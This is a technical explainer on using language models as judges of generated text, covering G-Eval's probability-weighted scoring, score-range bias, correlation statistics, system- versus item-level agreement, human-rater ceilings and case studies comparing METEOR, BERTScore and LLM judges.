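Many of these practices come from G-Eval (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023), which uses GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Its prompt contains a task description and one written criterion, such as coherence, graded from 1 to 5. The model first turns these into a list of evaluation steps, for example reading the article, identifying its key points and comparing the summary with them. The steps then go into the prompt with the article and the summary, and the model fills in the grade on a form at the end.

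Whole-number grades produce many ties, and Liu and colleagues noticed that one grade, such as 3, often dominated. They therefore weighted each possible grade by the probability that the model gave to it:

score = 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + 3 × p(3) + 4 × p(4) + 5 × p(5)

Suppose the judge gives one headline a probability of 0.1 for a 3, 0.6 for a 4 and 0.3 for a 5, and gives another headline 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 for the same grades. The most likely grade is 4 for both, but the probability-weighted averages are 4.2 and 3.8. Liu and colleagues could not get GPT-4's probabilities at the time, so they asked it 20 times with the randomness turned up and used the share of replies that gave each grade as its probability.

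Liu and colleagues tested G-Eval on SummEval, a benchmark of 1,600 news summaries that 16 systems wrote for 100 articles and that people graded from 1 to 5. The average rank correlation with the human grades was 0.514 for G-Eval with GPT-4, 0.225 for BERTScore and 0.192 for ROUGE-1. Most of that lead came from GPT-4 itself, which reached 0.479 when simply asked for a grade, with no criteria or steps. Leaving out only the steps gave 0.500, and leaving out only the weighting gave 0.502. The weighting helped the weaker GPT-3.5 more, raising its correlation from 0.346 to 0.401. Liu and colleagues also saw signs that the judge favoured machine-written summaries.

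Running the judge twenty times costs twenty times as much as running it once, and the benefit is limited. Averaging reduces random variation, which can remain even at the least random setting: Zarei and colleagues found that their two reasoning models did not always give the same verdict on identical calls. Averaging does not remove a consistent bias, such as a tendency to favour the second headline. The results also depend on how the runs are combined. In their news test, Kumar and colleagues counted an error if it was reported in any of three runs, which catches more errors than a majority vote but also raises more false alarms.

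### Numbering the scale

A five-point scale should work the same whether its lowest grade is 0 or 3. *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Fujinuma, 2025) tested this on SummEval by numbering the scale 0–4, 1–5, 2–6 and 3–7, with openly available models of up to 14 billion parameters. The table gives the rank correlation with human grades for coherence. The "corrected" columns show the results with the paper's remedy, which uses a smaller model to correct the judge.

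| Numbering | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama, corrected | Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| 1–5 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 2–6 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| 3–7 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.44 |

Changing only the labels raised Llama's correlation from 0.26 to 0.43. On the 2–6 scale, Llama models tended to give a score of 4 and the smaller Qwen models a score of 2, whatever the summary was like.

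The remedy, contrastive decoding, relies on models from the same family sharing these habits. For each possible grade, it takes the logarithm of the main model's probability and subtracts a weighted logarithm of the small model's. Suppose the main model gives 0.5 to a 4 and 0.4 to a 5, while the small model, which answers 4 to almost everything, gives them 0.7 and 0.1. With a weight of 0.5, the 4 scores −0.51 and the 5 scores 0.24, so the corrected grade is 5.

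The correction helps most where the numbering hurt results most, but it slightly lowered Llama's results on 0–4 and 3–7. It also needs a second model, access to both models' probabilities, and some human grades to choose the weight. Someone who only wants to grade headlines will find it easier to try two or three numberings on a small set that people have already graded.

Larger models may be less sensitive. Fujinuma found that Qwen's preference for a 2 on the 0–4 scale was weaker in larger models. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that changing the order or labels of the grades in the instructions did not fundamentally alter the spread of grades, except with the small model Qwen3-8B. Changing the score attached to a reference answer in the prompt did shift the spread substantially, which is another reason to leave the reference out.

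Some replies contain no usable grade, because the model writes a paragraph with no number or gives a 6 on a five-point scale. Fujinuma follows G-Eval in giving a headline the lowest score when the reply has no readable grade, and also reduces any grade above the maximum to the maximum. The first rule lowers a headline's score because of the judge's mistake. If the judge fails more often on one system's headlines, perhaps because they contain numbers or quotation marks, that system will look worse than it is. Asking the judge again and reporting how many replies remain unreadable avoids this.

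### What the judge encodes and what it reports

An inaccurate grade may mean that the model failed to detect a fault, or that it detected the fault and still gave the wrong number. Haldar and colleagues tried to tell these cases apart by examining the judges' internal activity. They had two open models of about 27 billion parameters, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, grade all 1,600 SummEval summaries on four criteria, using G-Eval's weighting and rounding the result. They recorded each model's activity just before it produced each grade and used a tool called a sparse autoencoder to break that activity down into separate features.

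For each criterion, only 42 to 87 features fired noticeably more often on either the summaries experts had rated well or those they had rated badly. The researchers trained a probe, a simple statistical model, on 1,280 summaries to predict the experts' grades from these features, then tested it on the other 320. The table shows agreement with the experts on an index where 1 is perfect, 0 is chance level, and a negative value means systematic disagreement.

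| Criterion | Gemma 3, reported grade | Gemma 3, probe | Qwen 3.5, reported grade | Qwen 3.5, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Consistency | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Fluency | −0.42 | 0.56 | −0.11 | 0.60 |
| Relevance | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

The probe did better in seven of eight cases, although the gains on relevance are small enough to be chance. Unlike the judge, it had also been trained on the experts' grades. To allow for that, Haldar and colleagues trained a similar model on only the probabilities that the judge gave to each grade. On fluency this reached 0.38 for Gemma 3 and 0.39 for Qwen 3.5, so most of the fluency gap came from how the judges used the scale. The remaining gap suggests that some information was not reflected in the grades. The probe can't show that the judges use this information when they grade. It could also have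 learned to recognise particular systems, since summaries from the same system appear in both the training and the test set, but the researchers found little sign of that.

The negative number for fluency is less alarming than it looks. The experts' typical fluency grade was 5 on 86% of the summaries, and the judges graded much more harshly. Before rounding, the judges' scores still ranked the summaries somewhat as the experts did, with correlations of 0.25 and 0.30. A judge can therefore be useful for ranking candidates even when its grades are too high or too low overall.

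The wording of the criterion may have contributed. SummEval's definition of fluency penalises capitalisation errors, and its summaries are all in lower case. The definition also penalises fragments and missing words, which would be a problem for headlines because they routinely drop "the" and "a". A strict judge would treat "Council approves new tram line to airport" as faulty English. If every candidate is written in that style, the judge may mark them all down equally, leaving the ranking unchanged. If one system writes full sentences and another writes headlines, the judge could prefer the wrong one, so the prompt should say that ordinary headline grammar is acceptable.

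## Measuring whether two scorers agree

METEOR returns a fraction and most LLM judges return a grade from 1 to 5, so comparing the numbers directly makes little sense. Agreement statistics measure whether two scorers put texts in the same order, or whether their scores rise and fall together. In the table below, the METEOR scores come from the 2005 formula, and the judge's grades for overall quality are invented.

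| Headline | METEOR | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Airport tram link wins city backing | 0.14 | 5 |
| Council approves tram line | 0.56 | 4 |
| Council rejects new tram line to airport | 0.84 | 1 |
| Council approves new tram line to airport after long and heated debate | 0.93 | 3 |

Four headlines make six pairs. The simplest statistic is the share of pairs that both scorers order the same way. Here they agree on only one pair, ranking the long headline above the false one, so the share is 1/6, or 17%. Kendall's tau is that share minus the share of pairs they order in opposite ways, so here it is 1/6 − 5/6 = −0.67. If there are no ties, a tau of t means that the scorers agree on (1 + t)/2 of the pairs, so a tau of 0.4 means they agree on 70%.

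Spearman's correlation compares ranks. For n texts, it is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a text's two ranks. With 1 as the worst rank, METEOR ranks the headlines 1, 2, 3, 4 and the judge ranks them 4, 3, 1, 2. The squared differences add up to 18, so the correlation is 1 − 108/60 = −0.80.

Pearson's correlation uses the scores themselves, with x̄ and ȳ as the two averages:

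r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

Pearson's correlation measures how close the points lie to a straight line, and it is also −0.80 here. Kendall's tau is usually closer to zero than Pearson's or Spearman's correlation on the same data, so a tau of 0.4 in one paper and a Spearman correlation of 0.55 in another may reflect similar agreement.

### Squeezed scales, outliers and ties

Shifting every score or stretching them all by the same factor leaves Pearson's correlation unchanged, so the narrow range of raw BERTScores doesn't lower it by itself. But if a metric bunches the scores of good texts more tightly than those of bad ones, Pearson's correlation drops even when the metric ranks the texts perfectly. Spearman's and Kendall's correlations depend only on order, so uneven spacing doesn't affect them. However, a gap of 0.001 still counts as a real difference in order, and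 many gaps that small are noise within BERTScore's narrow range.

Pearson's correlation is also very sensitive to outliers. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) re-examined the metrics from a 2019 translation competition. Over 22 English–German systems, a metric called YiSi-2 correlated with human ratings at 0.92, but the correlation fell to −0.01 without two systems that were far worse than the rest. However, dropping outliers can hide a metric's serious mistakes. On English–Russian, YiSi-2 gave a poor system a very high score, and dropping that system changes the correlation from −0.77 to 0.13.

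Ties are the main problem with five-point grades. Ten headlines graded from 1 to 5 produce at least five tied pairs out of 45, and usually many more. The common version of Kendall's statistic, tau-b, adjusts for ties in its denominator:

tau-b = (C − D) / √((C + D + T₁)(C + D + T₂))

C is the number of pairs that the scorers put in the same order, D is the number they put in opposite orders, and T₁ and T₂ are the numbers of pairs that only one scorer ties. A scorer gets no credit in tau-b for correctly tying two texts. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) gives an example with human scores of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2. A metric that gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1 gets one of the 15 pairs wrong, and a metric that gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 separates six pairs that the humans tied. The two metrics' tau-b values are almost equal, at 0.78 and 0.77.

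They prefer to measure the share of pairs on which the scorers agree, counting shared ties as agreement. This share is 93% for the first metric and 60% for the second. Counting ties this way would be unfair to METEOR and BERTScore, which hardly ever tie, so they treat close metric scores as equal, using the threshold that gives the best agreement. This approach suits careful ratings better than coarse ones, since two headlines that both get a 4 may not be equally good.

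These correlations don't measure whether a judge's grades are at the right level, so a judge that marks every text two points too low can still reach 1. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for identical grades and 0 for chance agreement, penalises such a shift. *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared G-Eval with expert ratings of relevance on SummEval. The median grades from each side had an alpha of 0.25, a tau of 0.47 and a Spearman correlation of 0.53. Using average grades instead raised the Spearman correlation to 0.59. Alpha is only useful when both scorers use the same scale, so it can't compare METEOR with a judge.

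### Ranking systems and ranking headlines

A scorer can rank systems correctly on average but still score the worse of two headlines higher for a particular story. System-level agreement is computed by averaging each system's scores over all articles, then correlating the two scorers' averages. Item-level agreement is computed by correlating the two scorers' scores for each article's candidates, then averaging the correlations over all articles.

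The invented scores below show how far apart the two can be. Each cell gives the METEOR score and then the judge's grade.

| | System 1 | System 2 | System 3 | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 1 | 0.30 / 5 | 0.32 / 4 | 0.34 / 3 | −1 |
| Article 2 | 0.30 / 5 | 0.32 / 4 | 0.34 / 3 | −1 |
| Article 3 | 0.60 / 5 | 0.40 / 3 | 0.20 / 1 | 1 |
| Average score | 0.40 / 5.00 | 0.35 / 3.67 | 0.29 / 2.33 | 1 |

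METEOR's and the judge's average scores rank the systems in the same order, so the system-level tau is 1. Within articles, the two scorers rank the systems in opposite orders for the first two and in the same order for the third, so the item-level tau is (−1 − 1 + 1)/3 = −0.33. The third article determines the order of the averages because METEOR's scores span 0.40 there, compared with 0.04 in the other two.

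A developer choosing which system to deploy needs system-level agreement, while an editor choosing among candidates for one story needs item-level agreement. With these scores, METEOR would not help the editor, because the candidates it scores highest get an average grade of 3.67 from the judge, the same as candidates picked at random. The perfect system-level result is weak evidence by itself, since two random orderings of three systems match one time in six.

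Some papers pool all the texts instead. Pooling the nine texts above gives a Pearson correlation of 0.49 and a tau-b of −0.10, so the same data can support opposite conclusions. In *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024) combined three correlations with four ways of grouping the scores and ranked 32 metrics with each combination. On SummEval, no two combinations gave the same ranking. When the researchers split the articles in half and ranked the metrics on each half, pooled Pearson correlations gave the most stable rankings, but that stability is of little use because pooling measures the wrong thing.

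The names also vary, so it helps to check each paper's formula. Some papers call item-level agreement "summary-level", "input-level" or "segment-level", while Gao and colleagues use "item level" for a correlation across the articles of a single system.

In real data, too, results can differ between the system and sentence levels. *Human vs Automatic Metrics* (2018), a study of generated text, found only one statistically significant system-level correlation between an automatic metric and human ratings. METEOR correlated with ratings of whether the text conveyed the right meaning. At the sentence level, where there were many more data points, all the correlations were significant, but those between metrics and human ratings were fairly low.

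### What makes agreement look too high

A few very bad systems raise system-level agreement, because any metric scores them low. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) measured this effect for summaries in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*. On SummEval, BERTScore's system-level tau with human ratings was 0.77 over all pairs of systems but 0.42 over the 20% of pairs with the closest BERTScores. For ROUGE-1, tau was 0.08 over pairs whose ROUGE-1 scores were within half a point of each other, about the size of improvement that papers typically report. These estimates are rough, because SummEval's 16 systems make only 120 pairs.

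Pooling texts from different articles can also exaggerate agreement. A short, simple story may be easy to summarise, so every system gets high scores on it from both METEOR and the judge. Pooled scores then correlate even if the scorers disagree on which summary of that story is best. *Planned Test-Time Scaling with Coordinated Reasoning Paths* (2026) warns of the same effect when reasoning problems differ in difficulty.

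The size of the effect follows from a formula in *A Unified Theory of Scale* (2026). Let a and b be the shares of each scorer's variance that lie between groups, which here are articles. Then:

pooled r = √(ab) × r between groups + √((1 − a)(1 − b)) × r within groups

If half of each scorer's variance lies between articles and the article averages correlate at 0.8, the pooled correlation is 0.4 even when the scorers don't agree at all within an article. Pooling can even reverse the sign of the correlation. In one of the paper's examples, scores correlate at 0.63 within every group but at −0.60 when pooled, because about three quarters of the variance lies between groups and the group averages are negatively correlated.

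Length can link two scorers that have little else in common. METEOR tends to reward length, and so do many judges. If each scorer correlates at 0.5 with length and they share nothing else, they will correlate at 0.25 with each other. A partial correlation removes this link:

partial r = (r − r₁r₂) / √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the scorers' correlations with length. An observed correlation of 0.40 would drop to (0.40 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.20.

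The choice of texts also affects measured agreement. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares judges with human raters on 300 responses, chosen to include equal numbers with low, middling and high judge scores. The paper warns that this wider range of scores inflates the agreement.

### What makes agreement look too low

Correlation falls when all the outputs are good, because only small differences remain to be ranked. *References Matter* reports generally lower item-level correlations with human ratings for summaries by LLMs than for those by SummEval's older systems. With few systems, the result can also depend heavily on which ones are included. Among German–English translation systems, Mathur and colleagues found that BLEU agreed perfectly with human ratings on the systems ranked second to fifth, but had a correlation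 of −1 on the top four.

When a judge gives every candidate for an article the same grade, the correlation for that article is undefined because the grades don't vary. Counting it as zero lowers the average, while dropping it can raise the average if the judge ties on the hardest articles. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag sorted a translation metric's scores into a few coarse bands, which made the scores constant within more groups of translations. Those groups dropped out, and the metric's average correlation rose by a wide margin. Ties are common with LLM judges. In their data, a GPT-4 judge gave equal scores to 47% to 70% of the pairs of translations of the same sentence, depending on the language.

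Random errors in the ratings also pull the correlation towards zero. Averaging over many articles cancels much of this noise, which is one reason system-level agreement is usually higher than item-level agreement.

### The ceiling set by human raters

Human raters disagree, so even a perfect scorer can't reach a correlation of 1 with their ratings. If a panel's average rating equals a text's true quality plus random error, the panel's reliability is the share of the variance in its average ratings that comes from true differences in quality. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) and *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) both derive the highest possible correlation with the panel, which is the square root of its reliability.

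Adding raters improves reliability. If two single raters correlate at R₁, a panel of k raters has a reliability of

Rₖ = kR₁ / (1 + (k − 1)R₁)

SummEval's three experts have an R₁ of 0.45 for relevance, so their average has a reliability (Rₖ) of 0.71. A perfect scorer could therefore reach a correlation of √0.71 = 0.84 with that average. Uto shows that the correlation between two raters, here 0.45, is too low to be the ceiling, although people often use it, because the panel's average is less noisy than one person's ratings. A scorer as error-prone as another expert would correlate with the panel's average at √(R₁ × Rₖ) = 0.57. A judge that reaches 0.50 thus exceeds the correlation between two experts but agrees with the panel less than another expert would.

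*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports this mistake in a test on questions about culture. The judges looked better than human raters on one criterion because they were compared with the average of three people, while the people were compared only with each other. When both were compared with individual raters, agreement was 0.418 for judges and 0.474 for people.

Cumlin's method estimates the ceiling from the spread of ratings for each text, so it also works when some texts have more raters than others. It needs at least 50 texts with three ratings each. In Cumlin's example, a model that predicts speech quality had a correlation of 0.62 with ratings of clean recordings. The ceiling for those recordings was 0.82, so noisy ratings explain part of the model's shortfall from a perfect correlation.

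When raters disagree on enough texts, a judge can look better than people. Elangovan and colleagues showed that even random labels can then appear to match the human majority better than people match each other. If two raters disagree on a text, their agreement on it is zero, so a random label can't do worse.

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) tested a fairer way to compare LLM judges with people on short texts about code. The researchers held out each human rater in turn and compared that person with the median of the others, then compared the judge with the median of the whole panel. The best judges from earlier studies fell below this human baseline overall, on code summaries, commit messages and code readability. GPT-4-turbo seemed to beat people at judging the content of code summaries that divided the raters. But a held-out person put in the judge's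 place seemed to do so too, so the advantage came from choosing disputed texts. Three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, were not consistently better.

### One judge, two panels

The ceiling formulas assume that raters make random errors around the right answer. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) shows what happens when two panels consistently rate different things. Narayanan argues that a correlation with human ratings depends on both the judge and the panel, so readers learn little about the judge if the panel isn't named.

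SummEval makes the test possible because three experts and five crowdworkers graded the same summaries on the same four criteria. Narayanan had Qwen2.5 models of six sizes grade every summary, using G-Eval's probability-weighted average, and correlated their grades separately with the experts' average and the crowdworkers' average. The table gives the Pearson correlations for the largest model, calculated over all the summaries together.

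| Criterion | Judge and experts | Judge and crowdworkers | Experts and crowdworkers | One crowdworker and the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

The judge agrees moderately with the experts and hardly at all with the crowdworkers. The experts predict the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge does, which suggests that the low agreement with crowdworkers isn't due to a weak judge. Making the judge 64 times larger raised its average correlation with the experts from 0.13 to 0.55, while its correlation with the crowdworkers stayed between 0.02 and 0.05.

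The crowdworkers agreed well with each other, so they were not grading at random either. Averaged over the four criteria, their panel's reliability was 0.83, almost the same as the experts' 0.84, so correcting for noisy ratings would not reveal any problem. However, the system that wrote the summary explains 18% to 34% of the variance in the experts' ratings but only about 1% in the crowdworkers', which is what chance would give. The source article explains 11% to 16% of the variance in the crowdworkers' ratings, against about 6% by chance. The crowdworkers' ratings are therefore nearly useless for comparing systems, which is SummEval's main purpose.

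Pooling summaries from different systems probably overstates the judge's agreement with the experts. For coherence, differences between systems account for 38% of the variance in the judge's grades and 30% in the experts'. By the pooling formula, these differences could contribute up to √(0.38 × 0.30) = 0.34 of the 0.57 correlation. If they contributed that much, the judge and the experts would correlate at only about 0.35 on summaries by the same system. The judge's grades also correlate with summary length, but removing the effect of length barely changed how strongly the grades separated the systems.

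The experts' reliability may be inflated too, because they could see each other's first-round grades when they graded a second time. The crowdworkers graded once, without seeing anyone else's grades, so the gap between the panels may come as much from the procedure as from expertise. Narayanan does not claim that either panel is right. The study shows that two panels can differ this much, but it covers only one dataset, one family of models and one prompt template, so it cannot show how often they do. Only SummEval, of the 13 datasets Narayanan checked, met the requirements of this text-by-text test.

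### What to report with a correlation

A correlation is hard to interpret without the level, the statistic, the number of systems and articles, and a confidence interval, which is a range of plausible values for the true correlation. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021) calculated such intervals for summary metrics in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*. On SummEval, with 16 systems and 100 articles, the 95% interval for ROUGE-2's system-level tau ran from −0.09 to 0.84. At those limits, ROUGE-2 may order between just under a tenth and just over half of the pairs of systems differently from human raters.

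They recommend the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws systems and articles at random from the data, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the correlation each time. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Redrawing only the articles makes the interval too narrow. In a test on new systems and articles, 95% intervals made this way contained the new system-level correlation only 70% of the time on SummEval. Redrawing both systems and articles raised this to 98%.

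Most intervals leave out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of reference. In *Does Summary Evaluation Survive Translation to Other Languages?* (2021), the interval for BERTScore's tau with relevance ratings widened by 40% when the reference summaries were also drawn at random. Scoring more articles with the metric can narrow the intervals without the expense of more human ratings. Deutsch and colleagues found in 2022 that scoring all 11,490 test articles, instead of only the 100 with human ratings, narrowed the system-level intervals on SummEval by 51% on average.

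A usable report might read: "Over 12 systems and 200 articles, METEOR and the judge had a system-level tau-b of 0.52 (95% interval 0.10 to 0.80, resampling both systems and articles) and a mean item-level tau-b of 0.21 (0.15 to 0.27). We left out 14 articles on which the judge gave every headline the same grade." If the comparison is with human ratings, the report should also include who the raters were, how many graded each text and whether they could see each other's grades.

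## What studies of summaries have found

Studies that score texts with both a metric and an LLM judge differ in their texts, judges, statistics and levels of analysis, so readers can't compare their correlations directly. In *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric*, Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025) describe the same problem in the papers that introduced the scorers. ROUGE's creator compared its scores with human judgments of news summaries, system by system. METEOR's creators used Chinese and Arabic translations, and the team behind GPTScore, an LLM-based scorer, pooled whole datasets of summaries, translations and dialogue. All reported good agreement with people, but their material differed too much for the figures to show which scorer is better.

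Three studies from 2026 each scored a set of outputs with both a metric and an LLM judge. They cover descriptions of computer code, pages of children's stories and answers to German law questions, but not ordinary news summaries.

### Code summaries

In *Context Matters*, Petrachini, de França and Araújo (2026) had three models describe 6,928 Python functions from 12 open-source projects. The references were the developers' own descriptions, with a median length of 94 characters. The models saw the function alone, the function with its surrounding code, or the function with its surrounding code and that code's existing documentation.

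METEOR and BERTScore scored every description against the developer's. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the code for a sample of about 1,000 functions for each model and setting. For each function, it ranked three descriptions: the developer's, one the model wrote with the surrounding documentation, and one the model wrote without it.

For all three models, both metrics and the judge gave higher scores to the descriptions written with documentation, but they differed on how much the documentation helped. The table shows the size of the improvement when the models saw the class (the group of related functions) that contains the function. By convention, 0.1 is a weak effect and 0.3 a medium one.

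| Model | METEOR | BERTScore | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.16 |

Gemini has the largest gain and DeepSeek the smallest on the metrics, while the judge's scores give the reverse order. That reversal is fragile, because when the judge had the whole file as context, DeepSeek's gain was the smallest (0.08) and the other two were equal (0.11). The metrics' large advantage for Gemini is more stable, but it never appears in the judge's scores. Sizes in different columns are only roughly comparable, since the researchers used a different test and far fewer texts for the judge.

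Petrachini and colleagues suggest that Gemini adopted the style of the surrounding documentation. That would make its descriptions look more like the developer's without making them much more informative. The resemblance doesn't seem to come from copying, because Gemini's descriptions shared fewer words with the surrounding documentation than the other models' did.

The judge ranked the developer's description, which served as the reference, first in 52% to 53% of comparisons with GPT-4o mini, 42% to 47% with DeepSeek, and only 8% to 10% with Gemini. Random ranking would put it first a third of the time. For Gemini, METEOR and BERTScore therefore measured similarity to texts that the judge usually ranked below Gemini's. Past a certain quality, a description can rank higher with the judge only by becoming less like the reference, which lowers its score on both metrics.

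The judge may be wrong about the references. Two of the researchers ranked the descriptions for 20 functions, and the judge agreed with each of them 65% to 70% of the time on whether documentation had helped. The researchers barely agreed with each other on the full rankings (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.11), so this check is too weak to show whether the judge is right. The study also compares average effects, which can match even if the metrics and the judge prefer different descriptions of the same function.

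### Story narration

*What Comes Next?* (Hyeon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests 32 system configurations on 900 pages from children's books. The systems continue each page with a picture, a line of speech and a passage of narration. BERTScore compares the narration with the book's real next page. Three open models (versions of Qwen3, Llama-Nemotron and Seed-OSS) also grade the narration from 1 to 10 on four criteria, and the researchers average the grades.

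Pipelines built on the largest models, such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, got high grades from the LLM judges but only modestly higher BERTScores than much weaker systems. The real pages average 107 characters, and the large models wrote more than 200. Hyeon and colleagues call this a verbosity trap because the extra detail is plausible and raises the judges' grades but doesn't suit a children's book.

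The grading instructions probably explain much of the gap. Judges assess whether a passage fits the book's details, follows from the current page, satisfies all the stated conditions, and is consistent in meaning with the real next page. The conditions specify emotions, actions and scenery, and a longer passage can cover more of them. The book's details include its genre and style, so a judge could mark a passage down for sounding wrong. But brevity is not a criterion, and the instructions tell judges not to penalise different wording too heavily. BERTScore gives higher scores to passages closer to a short text, so length has some effect on its scores, though not by design.

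### Legal answers, one at a time and by system

*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), a study of answers to German law questions, provides the clearest evidence on the level of analysis. Twelve systems answered 15 new exam cases, 581 published exam cases and 531 short questions of legal principle. GPT-5.4-mini graded each answer out of 100 with a detailed marking scheme. It received the question, an expert's answer and the system's answer, so the judge and the metrics used the same reference.

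On the 15 new cases, METEOR correlated with the judge at 0.61 and BERTScore at 0.48 (Pearson, over individual answers). Nagl and colleagues report that word overlap also broadly did better than embeddings on the other two sets. They attribute this to the rigid form of German exam answers, in which good solutions cite the same statutes and follow the same steps. News summaries have no such template, so METEOR's correlation with a judge would probably be lower on them.

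The results differ when scores are averaged over answers and used to rank the twelve systems. The table shows Spearman correlations with the judge. The paper reports the first row and the 0.97, and the other three figures were calculated from the average scores it gives for each system.

| Answers | METEOR | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| 15 new exam cases | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| 581 published exam cases | 0.74 | 0.97 |
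| 531 short questions | 0.86 | −0.03 |

BERTScore does much better on long exam answers once the scores are averaged, while METEOR hardly changes on the new cases (0.61 and 0.63). Five other LLM judges ranked the systems on those cases almost the same way as GPT-5.4-mini, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.97. BERTScore comes fairly close to those correlations on the new cases, but METEOR doesn't.

Length explains METEOR's ranking of the twelve systems. On the published cases, that ranking matches a ranking by average word count, except that one neighbouring pair, whose averages differ by 12 words, is swapped (a correlation of 0.99). The judge's ranking correlates with word count at 0.71, almost as high as its 0.74 correlation with METEOR. Counting words would have told a developer nearly as much about the judge's ranking as running METEOR.

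On the short questions, where average answers run from 49 to 167 words, METEOR now agrees with the judge more closely than BERTScore does. Eleven of the twelve systems have average BERTScores between 0.239 and 0.254, each with a margin of error of 0.007 to 0.009, so their order is mostly noise. The twelfth, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote the longest answers and got the lowest BERTScore, 0.220, but the judge ranked it third. METEOR's correlation of 0.86 with the judge again partly reflects answer length, which correlates at 0.90 with METEOR and 0.68 with the judge. Controlling for length with the partial-correlation formula leaves about 0.78. That suggests METEOR picked up something besides length, though twelve systems are too few to make the exact figure reliable.

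Nagl and colleagues also collected human grades for 45 solutions to the new cases. People wrote 15 without AI and 15 with its help, and LLMs wrote the rest. Three reviewers graded each solution without knowing its origin. METEOR, which measures word overlap, had a correlation of 0.72 with their average grade, nearly as high as the LLM judge's 0.76. METEOR's correlation must be partly due to the grading procedure, because the reviewers, like METEOR, compared each solution with the expert's answer. On the LLM-written solutions alone, the judge's correlation with the reviewers was 0.64.

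The same 45 solutions suggest that the judge does not strongly favor texts that resemble the reference. If it did, it would overrate solutions with high METEOR scores, but the judge's grade minus the reviewers' average correlates with METEOR at −0.43. The researchers conclude that the judge gives less credit for overlap than people do. However, the correlation would also be negative if the judge used a narrower range of grades than the reviewers. It would then grade the best solutions, which tend to have high METEOR scores, lower than the reviewers do, and the worst ones higher.

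### News summaries in Basque and Spanish

Barnes and colleagues compared automatic metrics and LLM judges with human ratings of news summaries. They had five LLMs summarize 45 Basque and 45 Spanish articles using four prompts each, giving 20 systems and 900 machine summaries per language. NLP specialists graded each summary from 1 to 5 on the five criteria described earlier, including how well it answers who, what, when, where, why and how. The researchers then ranked the 20 systems by each scorer's average and compared the rankings.

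The seven judges were two proprietary models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and five open ones: two sizes of Prometheus 2, two of Qwen2.5, and Selene Mini. Their prompt includes a human-written summary and presents it as an answer that deserves a score of 5. The table shows Spearman correlations with the human ratings.

| Criterion | METEOR, Basque | BERTScore F1, Basque | GPT-4o, Basque | METEOR, Spanish | BERTScore F1, Spanish | GPT-4o, Spanish |
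|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.03 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Consistency | −0.01 | 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| Fluency | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.76 | −0.08 | −0.23 | −0.06 |
| Relevance | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.51 | −0.19 | 0.62 | 0.22 |
| Who, what, when, where, why, how | 0.41 | 0.03 | 0.86 | 0.08 | −0.58 | 0.88 |

With only 20 systems, two unrelated scorers would show a correlation of about 0.45 or stronger, positive or negative, one time in twenty. By that standard, METEOR has no detectable relationship with any of the Spanish ratings, and in Basque it is detectably related only to coherence and fluency. However, the test put METEOR at a disadvantage because the researchers matched only exact lower-cased words, without stems or synonyms, and Basque words take many different endings.

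BERTScore comes closest to GPT-4o on coherence. The study doesn't report a correlation between the two, but their correlations with human ratings limit what it can be, by the same reasoning that gave the range of −0.28 to 1 for two correlations of 0.6. In Basque, BERTScore correlates with human ratings at 0.81 and GPT-4o at 0.91, so their correlation with each other must be at least 0.50.

That agreement may be less impressive than it looks. One of the four prompts asked for answers to the six questions and often produced lists, which the raters' guidelines penalised for coherence. Summaries from that prompt averaged 2.62 for coherence in Basque, against 3.61 to 3.82 for the other prompts, and the gap was just as wide in Spanish. A scorer that can tell a list from a paragraph will separate the five systems that used this prompt from most of the others, which raises system-level agreement.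 Agreement would probably be lower among systems that all write in paragraphs.

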